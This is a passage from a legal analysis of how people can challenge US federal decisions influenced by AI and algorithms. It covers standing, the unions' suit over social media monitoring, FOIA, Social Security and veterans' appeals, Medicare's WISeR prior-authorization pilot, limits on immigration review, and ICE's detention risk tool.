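A plaintiff does not have to prove that she would keep her benefit if the agency decided again without the model. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a court can remedy an injury by setting aside a decision based on a legal mistake, even if the agency might later reach the same result for a different reason. Courts also require less proof that a ruling would help the plaintiff when an agency skips a procedure meant to protect her. Someone denied a chance to comment on a rule need not prove that her comment would have changed it, but the rule must still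 threaten a concrete interest of hers.

### The unions' suit over social media monitoring

*UAW v. Department of State* raises most of these questions. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) sued in New York in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders’ Online Speech* (2025) reported the unions' claim that the monitoring had chilled the speech of thousands of members.

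In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that the State Department and Homeland Security run a program that uses AI and other automated tools to search the posts of noncitizens who are lawfully in the country for views the government dislikes. Under the program, officials also allegedly threaten people who hold those views with immigration enforcement. The unions claim the program violates the First Amendment and the APA, and they want a judge to stop it and order the agencies to delete the records it created.

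The government disputes that a single program exists. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes separate policies, press statements and enforcement actions by agencies that use different technologies. Some of the policies are public. Citizenship and Immigration Services, for example, reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. The State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and later extended the vetting to applicants for H-1B work visas.

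To show injury, the unions surveyed their members. The government's brief gives these results:

| Union | Respondents who already knew of the monitoring | Of those, changed their social media use | Noncitizen respondents | Of those, changed their social media use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |

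Members most often avoided criticizing the Trump administration or Israel, or expressing support for Palestinians. Some also went to fewer rallies and meetings, and some AFT members turned down leadership roles. Worried members were probably more likely to answer the surveys, so the percentages don't reliably describe the whole membership. But each union needs only one member with standing, so the unions also described 23 anonymous members, including their immigration status and how they had changed their behavior.

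The government argued that none of this was enough. It said the surveys did not show what each person had wanted to say, what she understood about the monitoring, or which agency she feared. Most of the UAW members who changed their behavior were US citizens, whom the alleged program does not cover. Of the 23 anonymous members, 21 had no pending application that would trigger a check. The other two, both permanent residents, did, but the unions had not alleged that the checks had led to anyone being denied. The complaint also named three permanent residents against whom the government had taken immigration action, but the government said they had not come to its attention through surveillance technology.

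These are substantial objections to the claim that AI monitoring in particular caused the members' fear, but they are less convincing as a reason to call the fear unreasonable. The government itself says that Citizenship and Immigration Services announced in April 2025 that it would consider "antisemitic activity on social media" as grounds for denying immigration benefits. A member who planned to apply later had reason to think about her posts before applying.

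The government was equally skeptical that the unions themselves had been harmed. It questioned how a member's silence about Israel could stop a union from representing her at work. The UAW had hired an immigration lawyer, and the AFT had paid for training on members' online presence. The government cited *Alliance* and called such spending voluntary. CWA had given no specific examples of spending. The government also argued that the case fell outside the unions' purpose as labor organizations and that immigration statutes barred the case from district court.

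The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represents the unions. In EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the unions replied that their members had already suffered injuries, including discrimination against their views and coercive threats. The unions also said the program interfered with their core work of organizing members and had forced them to divert resources.

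A week after that brief, the Supreme Court gave the unions another argument. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on April 29, 2026, concerned a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general for information about a religious nonprofit's donors. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the Court found a present injury to the group's First Amendment right of association. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) report in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the decision was unanimous and that it did not matter that no court had yet enforced the subpoena, because the demand alone would deter donors.

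The unions sent the decision to the judge on May 4. It supports their argument that people can suffer an injury when they stop associating with a group, before the government punishes anyone. But in that case New Jersey had made a formal demand of one named organization, while most of the unions' members had received no demand. The closest parallel to New Jersey's demand is the instruction to visa applicants to make their profiles public. The unions later sent the judge two more rulings, both from suits against Secretary of State Marco Rubio, including the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in a case brought by technology researchers.

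On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. He held that the court had jurisdiction and that the unions had standing both for themselves and for their members (docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). He ordered the government to answer the complaint by October 16. This was the unions' first major ruling in the case, according to EFF's *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (2026).

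The unions won at a stage when a judge generally accepts a plaintiff's plausible factual allegations. They will later need evidence, and the retirees who sued the Treasury lost at that later stage. Other district judges are free to disagree with Hellerstein, who has not decided whether the monitoring is lawful or how much of it depends on AI.

### How people learn that a model was involved

The unions could point to public announcements, but Pratt has only a letter that mentions "inconsistent information". The Biden administration's 2024 AI memorandum told agencies to notify people when a covered AI system led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. M-25-21, which replaced it, does not list that notice among its required practices.

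Pratt can check the agency's privacy notices as well as its AI inventory. The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a notice describing each system of records from which it retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number. Agencies must also publish notices before many computer matches that compare records from different agencies to check eligibility for benefits. Pratt could learn from a matching notice which databases the agency compares, but not what happened in her case.

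A third kind of document, the privacy impact assessment, describes how a new system handles personal information. But outsiders may be unable to sue an agency that fails to prepare one. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that EPIC lacked standing to demand assessments for a planned census question on citizenship. EPIC had not shown that the missing assessments harmed its members' privacy or caused the kind of informational injury the law was meant to prevent.

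Leaks sometimes reveal tools that agencies have not disclosed. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media used leaked emails to reveal ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify. Homeland Security did not list the app in its public inventory until January 2026, so someone whom agents scanned in the first months would have found nothing about it there.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request an agency's records without explaining why, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. If it misses the deadline or refuses, the requester can sue. She does not have the standing problems described above, because being denied records she is legally entitled to is itself an injury. FOIA also contains its own waiver of immunity, and the agency has to justify whatever it withholds.

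FOIA covers existing records, so asking "Did AI decide my case?" may produce nothing. Pratt should instead request the model's impact assessment, test results, purchase contract and instructions to staff about flagged files. She should also use the Privacy Act to request her own file, which is where a score or flag would appear. The agency might withhold a vendor's confidential business information, internal deliberations, or details that would help people evade an investigation. It must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

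A request for data can reveal more than a request for documents about the software. ICE has used a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people it arrests. The New York Civil Liberties Union used FOIA to obtain figures on those decisions at ICE's New York office. Until mid-2017, the office released about 47 percent of the people the tool rated low-risk. Over roughly the next two years, it released 3 percent of them. ICE had also changed the tool so it could no longer recommend release.

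Those figures became central evidence in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a 2020 lawsuit alleging that the office had secretly adopted a policy of detaining almost everyone. Judge Hellerstein, who now has the unions' case, granted a preliminary injunction. The plaintiffs did not need the tool's code, because the change in outcomes was strong evidence that officials were no longer deciding each case individually.

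Pratt may not have time to finish a FOIA lawsuit, which can take years, before her deadline to challenge the loss of her benefit. The letter and her missing payments are enough to establish standing without one. If she also wants to challenge the model, she can allege its use "on information and belief", meaning she has reason to believe it but lacks direct proof. Judges are more willing to accept such an allegation when the defendant holds the facts, but she would need something to support it, such as an inventory entry and a letter whose wording fits a computer match. She could then seek the agency's records in the lawsuit over her benefit.

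## Benefits decisions and the claims process that comes first

Pratt has to use the Social Security Act's route to court, which requires going through the agency's own appeals first. Lawyers call this kind of requirement channeling.

### How the Social Security Act replaces an APA suit

Section 405(g) of title 42 of the U.S. Code lets a person sue in her local federal district court within 60 days of a "final decision" that the agency made after a hearing. Section 405(h) bars anyone from using section 1331 of title 28, on which APA suits normally rely, "to recover on any claim arising under" the Act's benefit provisions. According to Justia's summary of *Califano v. Sanders* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the APA itself does not give district courts jurisdiction over Social Security decisions.

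The leading case on how far this requirement reaches is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shalala v. Illinois Council on Long Term Care, Inc.* (2000). An association of about 200 nursing homes challenged federal rules on Medicare penalties for poor care, on general legal grounds and before the government had penalized anyone. Medicare, like Social Security, requires plaintiffs to go through the agency before suing, and five justices held that the requirement applied to the homes. A plaintiff cannot avoid it by making a constitutional argument, asking for an injunction instead of payment, or challenging a general policy instead of a single decision.

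Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that channeling lets an agency explain or correct its policies before many different judges interfere with them. He acknowledged that the delay would sometimes hurt people, but said Congress had chosen to accept that harm. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, would have let the homes sue at once, because courts usually presume that people can challenge a rule before the government enforces it against them. The majority recognized an exception only where channeling would prevent judicial review altogether, not where it would merely cause one person inconvenience or cost.

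Pratt can therefore still argue that the decision was arbitrary and that the agency needed to take public comment on the model, but she has to do so in a suit about her benefit. People who instead object to the sharing of Social Security records, as the plaintiffs did in the SAVE case, can argue that section 405(h) does not apply to them because they are not seeking benefits.

### Pratt's appeals, stage by stage

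| Stage | Who decides | Deadline to start it | What Pratt can do about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | Someone who took no part in the first decision | 60 days after the letter | Correct the mistaken record and ask for her file |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge, who works for the agency | 60 days after reconsideration | Testify and ask the judge to subpoena documents |
| Appeals Council | The agency's last level of review | 60 days after the hearing decision | Object that nobody showed her the flag |
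| Federal court | A district judge | 60 days after the agency's final decision | Challenge the decision and the policy behind it |

According to Wiki Law School's *Social Security/Judicial Review of Agency Decisions*, the agency presumes a letter arrived five days after its date. If Pratt spent her first six months without payments waiting for a better explanation, she has missed the deadline for reconsideration. She can ask for more time if she has a good reason, such as illness or a misleading letter from the agency.

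The average time for an initial disability claim fell by 40 days, or 17 percent, between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Those figures imply a wait of roughly 195 days. But Pratt is appealing, and people waited about 11 months on average for a hearing decision in fiscal year 2024. A wait that long would cost her another $11,000 in missed payments.

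If the agency decides that a person's medical condition no longer disables her, she can keep receiving payments until the hearing decision on her appeal by asking within 10 days of receiving the letter. She may have to repay them if she loses. Pratt's letter mentioned only "inconsistent information", so the agency could argue that it stopped her benefit for a reason unrelated to her health and that this protection does not apply.

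The wording of the letter could also help Pratt. When the agency makes an unfavorable decision about disability, section 405(b) requires it to discuss the evidence and give its reasons in understandable language. If the agency did decide that she was no longer disabled, the letter's two words about inconsistency probably do not satisfy that requirement.

In *Smith v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a claimant who has had a hearing but misses the Appeals Council's deadline can ask a court to review the council's dismissal of her late appeal. If she never had a hearing and later asks the agency to reopen its decision, *Sanders* generally prevents a court from reviewing a refusal, except on a constitutional claim.

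The judge must accept the agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, which is a fairly low standard. The judge can affirm or reverse the decision, or send the case back to the agency. If Pratt discovers only after her hearing that the model often confuses people with similar names, she could ask the judge to order the agency to consider that evidence. She must show that it matters to her case and that she had good cause for not producing it earlier. The agency's failure to disclose the model would be a strong reason for the delay.

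She may also be able to raise a legal argument about the model for the first time in court. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), the Supreme Court held that claimants do not lose an argument by leaving it out of their request to the Appeals Council. *Carr v. Saul* (2021) applied similar reasoning to claimants who had not argued at their hearings that the agency's judges were unconstitutionally appointed. But those judges could not have fixed their own appointments, whereas a judge at Pratt's hearing could disregard the flag, so she would be safer raising the argument as soon as she suspects there is a flag.

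### Going to court before the appeals are finished

The rule that a person must finish her appeals has an exception, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits and argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing beforehand. He had answered the agency's questionnaire and written to say that he was still disabled, but he sued without asking for reconsideration or a hearing.

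The Supreme Court divided the "final decision" requirement into two parts. A claimant must always present a claim to the agency, and Eldridge's answers met this requirement. But a court can excuse the claimant from the remaining appeals if the lawsuit is separate from (“collateral” to) the claim for benefits and waiting would cause harm that back payments could not repair. Eldridge met both conditions, though he lost his constitutional argument.

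The Ninth Circuit's *Johnson v. Shalala* adds a third condition, that finishing the appeals would serve no purpose. In that case, the government argued that a challenge to a published Social Security policy is never collateral if it alleges a conflict with a statute. The court disagreed because a judge could decide whether the policy was lawful without deciding who should receive benefits.

The same distinction applies to Pratt's claims. A claim that the flag is wrong and the agency should restore her $1,000 a month is a claim for benefits, so she has to finish her appeals first. She could also claim that the agency must tell people about a flag before acting on it, and a court could rule for her on that without deciding whether she is eligible. Her eviction is evidence of harm that later payments would not repair.

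### The secret policy in Bowen v. City of New York

The best precedent for someone harmed by a hidden model is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986). Social Security's regulations set out five steps for deciding whether a person is disabled. If a severe condition did not match an official list of impairments, the last two steps required staff to assess what work that person could still do. From 1978 until at least early 1983, the agency's policy was instead to presume that anyone with a mental illness that did not match the list could do unskilled work.

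The agency imposed the presumption without publishing it, using internal memos and sending files back to the state offices that made the first decisions. Doctors in those offices came under pressure to reach conclusions they did not believe. New York City, state officials and eight individuals sued on behalf of a class of more than 50,000 people, many of whom had missed a deadline or never appealed.

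The trial judge ruled that the policy was illegal, and the Supreme Court unanimously let the whole class benefit from that ruling. The 60-day limit for going to court did not run while the agency's secrecy kept people from learning that it had violated their rights. The Court also excused people who had not finished their appeals within the agency, even if they still had time to do so. It reasoned that they were challenging a procedure instead of asking the court for benefits, and that going through the appeals could make their illnesses worse.

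The trial judge ordered the agency only to reopen the cases, decide them properly, and meanwhile resume payments to people whose benefits it had terminated. Some claimants could still lose under the correct procedure. The justices also warned that their ruling did not cover every unlawful internal policy, and that people who say the agency misapplied its rules in their own cases should normally use the appeals process.

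### Whether an undisclosed model is a secret policy

Suppose an internal instruction tells Social Security staff to stop payment on any flagged file unless the beneficiary proves the flag wrong. If the regulations require staff to weigh the evidence themselves, that instruction closely resembles the presumption in *City of New York*. It applies to everyone, replaces an individual assessment, and would not appear in a letter like Pratt's.

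The agency would first argue that the model was not secret. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1986, its lawyers disputed the trial judge's use of the word "secret," according to the Court's transcript. Today they could point to an entry in the AI inventory or a published notice of a computer match. But an entry showing that a model exists does not show that staff must follow it. In *Dixon v. Shalala* (1995), the Second Circuit extended the deadline for people whom Social Security had turned down under a public regulation, because the agency had systematically misapplied the regulation without telling them.

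A better answer is that the model uses individual facts. The presumption in *City of New York* was illegal because it applied regardless of them, while a fraud model compares each person's own records. If the flag only prompts an employee to examine Pratt's file, and the employee misreads it, that is an individual error of the kind appeals can correct. An administrative law judge could look at her bank statements and reject the flag. The New York claimants were less likely to get such a correction, because hearing judges gave great weight to the medical assessments that the policy had distorted.

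Pratt would also struggle to prove that the instruction exists. The New York plaintiffs learned the full extent of the policy only through their lawsuit, and she would need some evidence of her own before her case could get that far. Secrecy also does not suspend a deadline forever, and the 60 days can start to run once she has had a reasonable chance to learn the facts, perhaps from a news report.

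*City of New York* therefore helps a person who challenges a hidden instruction to follow a model's output much more than a person who simply did not know a model existed.

The tools that Social Security has described publicly differ in how easily they could be challenged. Quick Disability Determinations, which picks out likely approvals, would be hard to challenge because applications it doesn't select still receive a full decision. Software that analyzes medical records is a likelier subject for a lawsuit. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an official who says a data exchange can deliver complete, structured records "within seconds or minutes", and software can search structured records more easily. If a tool's summary left out a surgeon's report and the decision-maker relied on the summary, the claimant could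 raise the omission in an ordinary appeal, and the report itself would show the mistake.

### Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization

Medicare is the federal health program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. On January 1, 2026, it began a six-year payment trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, and the companies that run it use AI.

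The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes the procedure in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). A doctor can ask one of six technology companies to approve a service in advance. If the company declines and the doctor provides the service anyway, the contractor that normally pays Medicare claims must deny the claim. If the doctor doesn't ask, the company reviews the claim before payment and the contractor follows the company's decision.

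The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, says licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. But those clinicians review cases for the companies. GAO concluded that the notice launching the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care*.

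The companies also have a financial interest in the result. They can earn up to 20 percent of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). They lose the payment if a patient wins on appeal. CMS also reduces it for poor quality scores, but only by 5 to 10 percent, according to records that EFF obtained.

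The available data on denials are incomplete but troubling. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, denied more than it approved. EFF's complaint says that in Texas the program approved 62 percent of requests initially and 84 percent after human review. If both figures describe the same requests, reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals. That suggests human review helps, but also that the initial refusals were often wrong.

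EFF compares the Texas figures with an approval rate above 92 percent in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The comparison is not very informative because CMS chose services for WISeR that it already suspected of waste. Ohio's early approval rate may be artificially high, because Innovaccer, the company there, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

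Delay may have hurt patients as much as denial. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to respond within three. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published more than 800 pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, including letters in which CMS pressed four of the six companies to fix problems. CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters. Missing and incomplete letters matter legally because a patient who receives no reasons will find it harder to appeal.

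Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous." Federal officials told Tahir that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Hanson found that the companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and that the CMS letters do not show whether anyone lost medically necessary care.

### Obstacles to a lawsuit over WISeR

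A patient can appeal a denied Medicare claim through two reviews by contractors, a hearing before an administrative law judge and a review by the Medicare Appeals Council. She can then sue in federal district court if the dispute involves at least about $1,900. A single injection may cost less than that, but the rules let people combine some claims to reach that amount.

A patient whose doctor will not proceed without approval has no denied claim to appeal. In *Heckler v. Ringer* (1984), Medicare had decided not to pay for a certain operation, and Freeman Ringer said he could not afford it without Medicare. The Supreme Court held that he still had to have the operation, submit a claim and appeal the denial before he could sue.

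Another barrier to challenging the whole trial is 42 U.S.C. § 1315a(d)(2), which bars judicial review of several choices made by the office Congress created in 2010 to run such trials. These include which models to test, which organizations take part, and the "elements, parameters, scope, and duration" of a model. The government would say that the use of AI and the companies' share of the savings are elements of WISeR. A patient could reply that she is challenging the refusal of her own claim under Medicare's existing coverage rules, which the trial did not change.

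The bar may not protect an agency that skips a required procedure. In December 2020, federal judges in Maryland and California blocked a trial program that would have tied some Medicare drug payments to prices abroad, because the health department had adopted it without public comment. Those rulings were possible only if the bar did not cover that kind of claim.

GAO's decision offers some support for a similar challenge to WISeR. GAO concluded that the launch notice is a rule under the APA's definition and substantially affects patients and doctors, rejecting the department's argument that the notice was only guidance. However, the decision does not bind courts, and GAO made it under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress but does not let people sue when agencies fail to do so. CMS could also cite the notice's statement that WISeR leaves coverage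 and payment unchanged, and the plaintiffs would still have to satisfy *Illinois Council*.

EFF's lawsuit, filed in California on March 25, 2026, seeks records under FOIA and does not challenge a denial, so it does not test any of this. It has still produced useful evidence for people who might challenge one. According to EFF, CMS has released its agreements with the six companies and the guide it uses to audit them.

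Doctors may have less reason to sue over time, because CMS planned to exempt those who get approval for 90 percent of at least 10 requests, according to the National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). Congress could also end the WISeR pilot before a court rules. A House committee voted in June to block its funding, as Healthcare Dive reported, but the Senate refused in July to take up a repeal. The stopgap law that now funds the government expires on December 11.

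### Veterans' benefits

Veterans have a separate system with stricter limits. Under 38 U.S.C. § 511, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs decides every question of law and fact necessary to a benefits decision, and ordinary courts may not review those decisions. A veteran generally has a year to seek further review within the department or appeal to its Board of Veterans' Appeals. After the board decides, the veteran has 120 days to appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, a specialist court in Washington. The Federal Circuit can then review legal questions.

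In *Veterans for Common Sense v. Shinseki* (2012), two veterans' groups sued in an ordinary federal court over long delays in mental health care and disability claims. The full Ninth Circuit held that section 511 barred those claims, because a judge could not tell whether a delay was unreasonable without examining individual veterans' cases. The court did have jurisdiction over a challenge to procedures at the department's regional offices, because a judge could assess those without reviewing individual decisions, but the groups lost that claim on the merits.

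A suit alleging that AI makes the department reject valid claims would probably fail under the first holding, because the judge would have to consider which claims were valid. A suit arguing that every veteran should receive notice of an automated assessment resembles the challenge to procedures.

Under 38 U.S.C. § 502, veterans can also ask the Federal Circuit directly to review the department's rules, an option Social Security claimants lack. In a 2020 case brought by the National Organization of Veterans' Advocates, the court held that these rules can include an interpretive rule in the department's internal manual for claims staff. If the manual told staff how much weight to give a model's output, an affected veteran could try to challenge that instruction in that court without first completing a benefits claim.

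Claims technology could plausibly cause an error in a veteran's benefits decision. Department of Veterans Affairs officials told Congress in July that AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). At the time, Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported that claims technology was producing incorrect information. If such an error affects a veteran's disability rating, she will normally have to correct it through the department's own appeals.

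### Why other benefit claims usually run against states

A state office often makes the first decision on a Social Security disability claim, but it acts for the federal agency, so the claimant's appeals remain federal. For Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment insurance, state agencies decide for themselves who qualifies. Federal law requires states to offer a hearing to people they turn down, and anyone who loses the hearing can usually go to state court.

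She can also sue state officials in federal court under section 1983, as people have done over state benefit algorithms. She may reach federal court sooner than Pratt would. In *Williams v. Reed* (2025), Alabama had required people to finish the state's process before suing over delays in their unemployment claims, even though those delays kept them from finishing it. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the state could not use that requirement to block their section 1983 claims.

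In a Section 1983 suit, a state's constitutional immunity generally prevents a federal court from ordering it to pay past benefits. The Supreme Court's decision in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) made it harder for individuals to use Section 1983 to enforce conditions that Congress attaches to Medicaid money.

People can realistically sue a federal agency when the agency itself makes a decision. If the federal health department approved a state's plan to cut off Medicaid recipients flagged by a model, those recipients could challenge the approval under the APA. They would still have to dispute errors in their individual scores with the state.

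## Immigration decisions and the limits on district courts

Pratt can take her case to a district judge once she has finished Social Security's appeals, but a noncitizen facing deportation usually can't go to a district judge. The noncitizen appears before an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, and can appeal to the department's Board of Immigration Appeals. She then has 30 days to file a petition for review in a federal court of appeals. Under 8 U.S.C. § 1252, this petition is the normal way to contest a deportation order, legally called a removal order, in court.

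Section 1252 also bars courts from reviewing several other kinds of immigration decisions. The APA does not override these bars, because its section 702 preserves other limits on judicial review. Whether a noncitizen can challenge an AI tool in district court therefore depends largely on which decision the tool influenced.

### Green cards and other discretionary decisions

Section 1252(a)(2)(B) bars courts from reviewing decisions on several kinds of relief, including green cards (permanent residence) for people already in the country. It also bars review of most other decisions that immigration statutes leave to the discretion of the Attorney General or the Secretary of Homeland Security, though not the granting of asylum. A court of appeals can still consider constitutional claims and questions of law, but only on a petition for review.

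The leading case is *Patel v. Garland* (2022). Pankajkumar Patel had ticked a box on a Georgia driver's license application saying he was a US citizen. He called it an honest mistake, but an immigration judge did not believe him and refused him a green card. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that no court could review the facts behind that refusal. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that the ruling would leave even obvious factual errors uncorrected.

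His objection applies to errors in data. Suppose a screening model adds another man's arrest to an applicant's file, and an immigration judge denies him a green card because of it. Whether police ever arrested him is a question of fact, so under *Patel* a court could not correct the mistake. He would need a legal argument, such as that the immigration judge refused to let him see the record.

Citizenship and Immigration Services approved Amina Bouarfa's petition for her noncitizen husband, then revoked the approval after concluding that he had earlier entered a sham marriage. A statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security revoke an approval "at any time" for what he considers good cause. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this wording gave the agency discretion, so courts could not review the revocation.

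If the agency had found a sham marriage when it first considered the petition, the law would have required a denial, which a court could have reviewed. The justices noted that Bouarfa could file a new petition and sue if the agency denied it. A fraud model that rechecks approved petitions is therefore harder to challenge in court than one that screens new petitions.

### Removal proceedings and the decision to start them

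Section 1252(g) bars claims arising from the government's decision to "commence proceedings, adjudicate cases, or execute removal orders". In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), eight noncitizens said the government had chosen them for deportation because they belonged to a Palestinian political group. The Supreme Court held that section 1252(g) barred their suit. It added that people in the country unlawfully generally cannot use selective enforcement as a defense to deportation, but left open a possible exception for rare cases of outrageous discrimination.

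If an AI system selected a person for removal because of her opinions, she would face the same obstacle if she sued over the decision to begin her case. But the Court also said that section 1252(g) covers only the three actions it names. Justice Scalia listed steps that fall outside it, including decisions to open an investigation and "to surveil the suspected violator", which helps people who challenge the monitoring itself.

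Section 1252(b)(9) is broader. It lets courts consider "all questions of law and fact" arising from an action or proceeding to remove someone only when they review the final removal order. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York cites a 2026 decision in which the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, applied this provision to Mahmoud Khalil. Khalil, a permanent resident who had taken part in protests at Columbia University, argued that his detention and the attempt to deport him violated the First Amendment. The court held that a district judge could not hear those claims because a court of appeals could review them meaningfully later. It noted that it disagreed with the Second Circuit, which covers New York, about claims of unlawful detention.

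The Supreme Court limited the reach of both provisions in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children and allowed them to work. The justices held that neither provision prevented courts from reviewing that decision. The plaintiffs were not contesting a removal order, a decision to seek one, or the process for deciding who was removable, and ending the program did not start a removal case against anyone.

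### Injunctions for a whole class

Even when a district court can hear a case, section 1252(f)(1) limits what it can order. The court may "enjoin or restrain the operation" of the statutes on inspection, detention and removal only as they apply to an individual noncitizen in proceedings. Only the Supreme Court may do so more broadly.

In *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), detained noncitizens had won class-wide orders requiring bond hearings after six months of detention. They argued that an injunction making officials follow a statute does not restrain the statute's operation. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, six to three. It held that lower courts cannot issue class-wide orders requiring officials to take or refrain from actions that carry out the covered statutes, even if the officials are misapplying them.

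The limit does not cover every immigration program. For example, the asylum and green card statutes are outside the covered part of the code. The Court also said that a judge may block the unlawful operation of a statute outside that part even if the order has some "collateral effect" on a statute inside it.

### Challenges to a policy instead of a decision

The most useful precedent for challenging an AI system is *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center* (1991), which predates the current section 1252. Congress had created an amnesty for farmworkers and barred courts from reviewing "a determination respecting an application" except in a deportation case. Applicants and groups that supported them said the immigration agency did not let people answer the evidence against them, provided too few interpreters and kept no proper record of interviews.

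The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that a district court could hear the case. The bar referred to a single determination, while the plaintiffs were challenging practices that affected everyone. Sending them to a court of appeals would also have been impractical, because that court would have seen only one person's case file, which would not contain the evidence needed to prove a general pattern.

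That reasoning applies well to software. A single applicant's file may not show that officials used a model at all, let alone how often the model makes mistakes with applicants from one country. For several years, Homeland Security's AI inventory included Asylum Text Analytics, which looks for copied passages in asylum applications that may indicate fraud. If such a tool regularly mistook a translator's standard phrases for plagiarism, applicants could discover the pattern only by comparing many files.

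The government can answer that Congress used broader words in section 1252(b)(9) than in the amnesty statute. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of that argument in *J.E.F.M. v. Lynch* (2016), when children facing deportation claimed a right to government-paid lawyers. It held that they had to raise the claim through petitions for review, even if it challenged a general practice, because it arose from their removal proceedings. *McNary* is therefore more useful to people challenging a decision made outside removal proceedings, such as the denial of a work permit.

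### Visa refusals abroad

Courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's visa decision, even where no statute forbids review. Judges developed this rule, called consular nonreviewability, because decisions about who may enter the country can affect foreign relations. They make a narrow exception when a refusal burdens a US citizen's constitutional rights, and then ask only whether the government had a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason". In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a citizen has no constitutional right to have her noncitizen husband admitted, so she could not use the exception.

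*Al-Shakliah v. Rubio*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows how much the rule protects. A Yemeni chemist and a Sudanese doctor each learned that a US embassy had approved visas for their families. After the President restricted entry from both countries in June 2025, consular officers canceled the visas. The doctor had already resigned from his job and rented a home in Michigan, where a hospital had offered him a training post. The judge held that neither family could challenge its own refusal, but he did not dismiss the whole case, because the families had also challenged what they said was a general policy of treating limits on entry as a ban on issuing visas.

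If an AI system flagged a visa applicant's posts and an officer then refused her visa, her suit over the refusal would probably fare no better. She might have a claim if she could plausibly allege that the State Department had told officers to refuse everyone the system flagged.

### The detention tool in New York

*Velesaca v. Decker* shows how a challenge to a policy that includes an algorithm can work. After ICE arrests someone for a suspected immigration violation, it can often choose whether to detain her while her case is pending. The statute bars courts from reviewing that choice in an individual case, but both sides in *Velesaca* accepted that an officer must consider each person separately.

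When ICE introduced its risk assessment tool in 2013, the tool could recommend releasing a person, setting bond, detaining the person without bond, or referring the decision to a supervisor. According to the complaint, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017. After that, the tool could recommend only detention without bond or referral to a supervisor.

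David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analyzed ICE's data for the plaintiffs. Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, set out his figures for the New York office:

| Outcome | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
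| All cases: given bond | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Rated low-risk: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Rated low-risk: given bond | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
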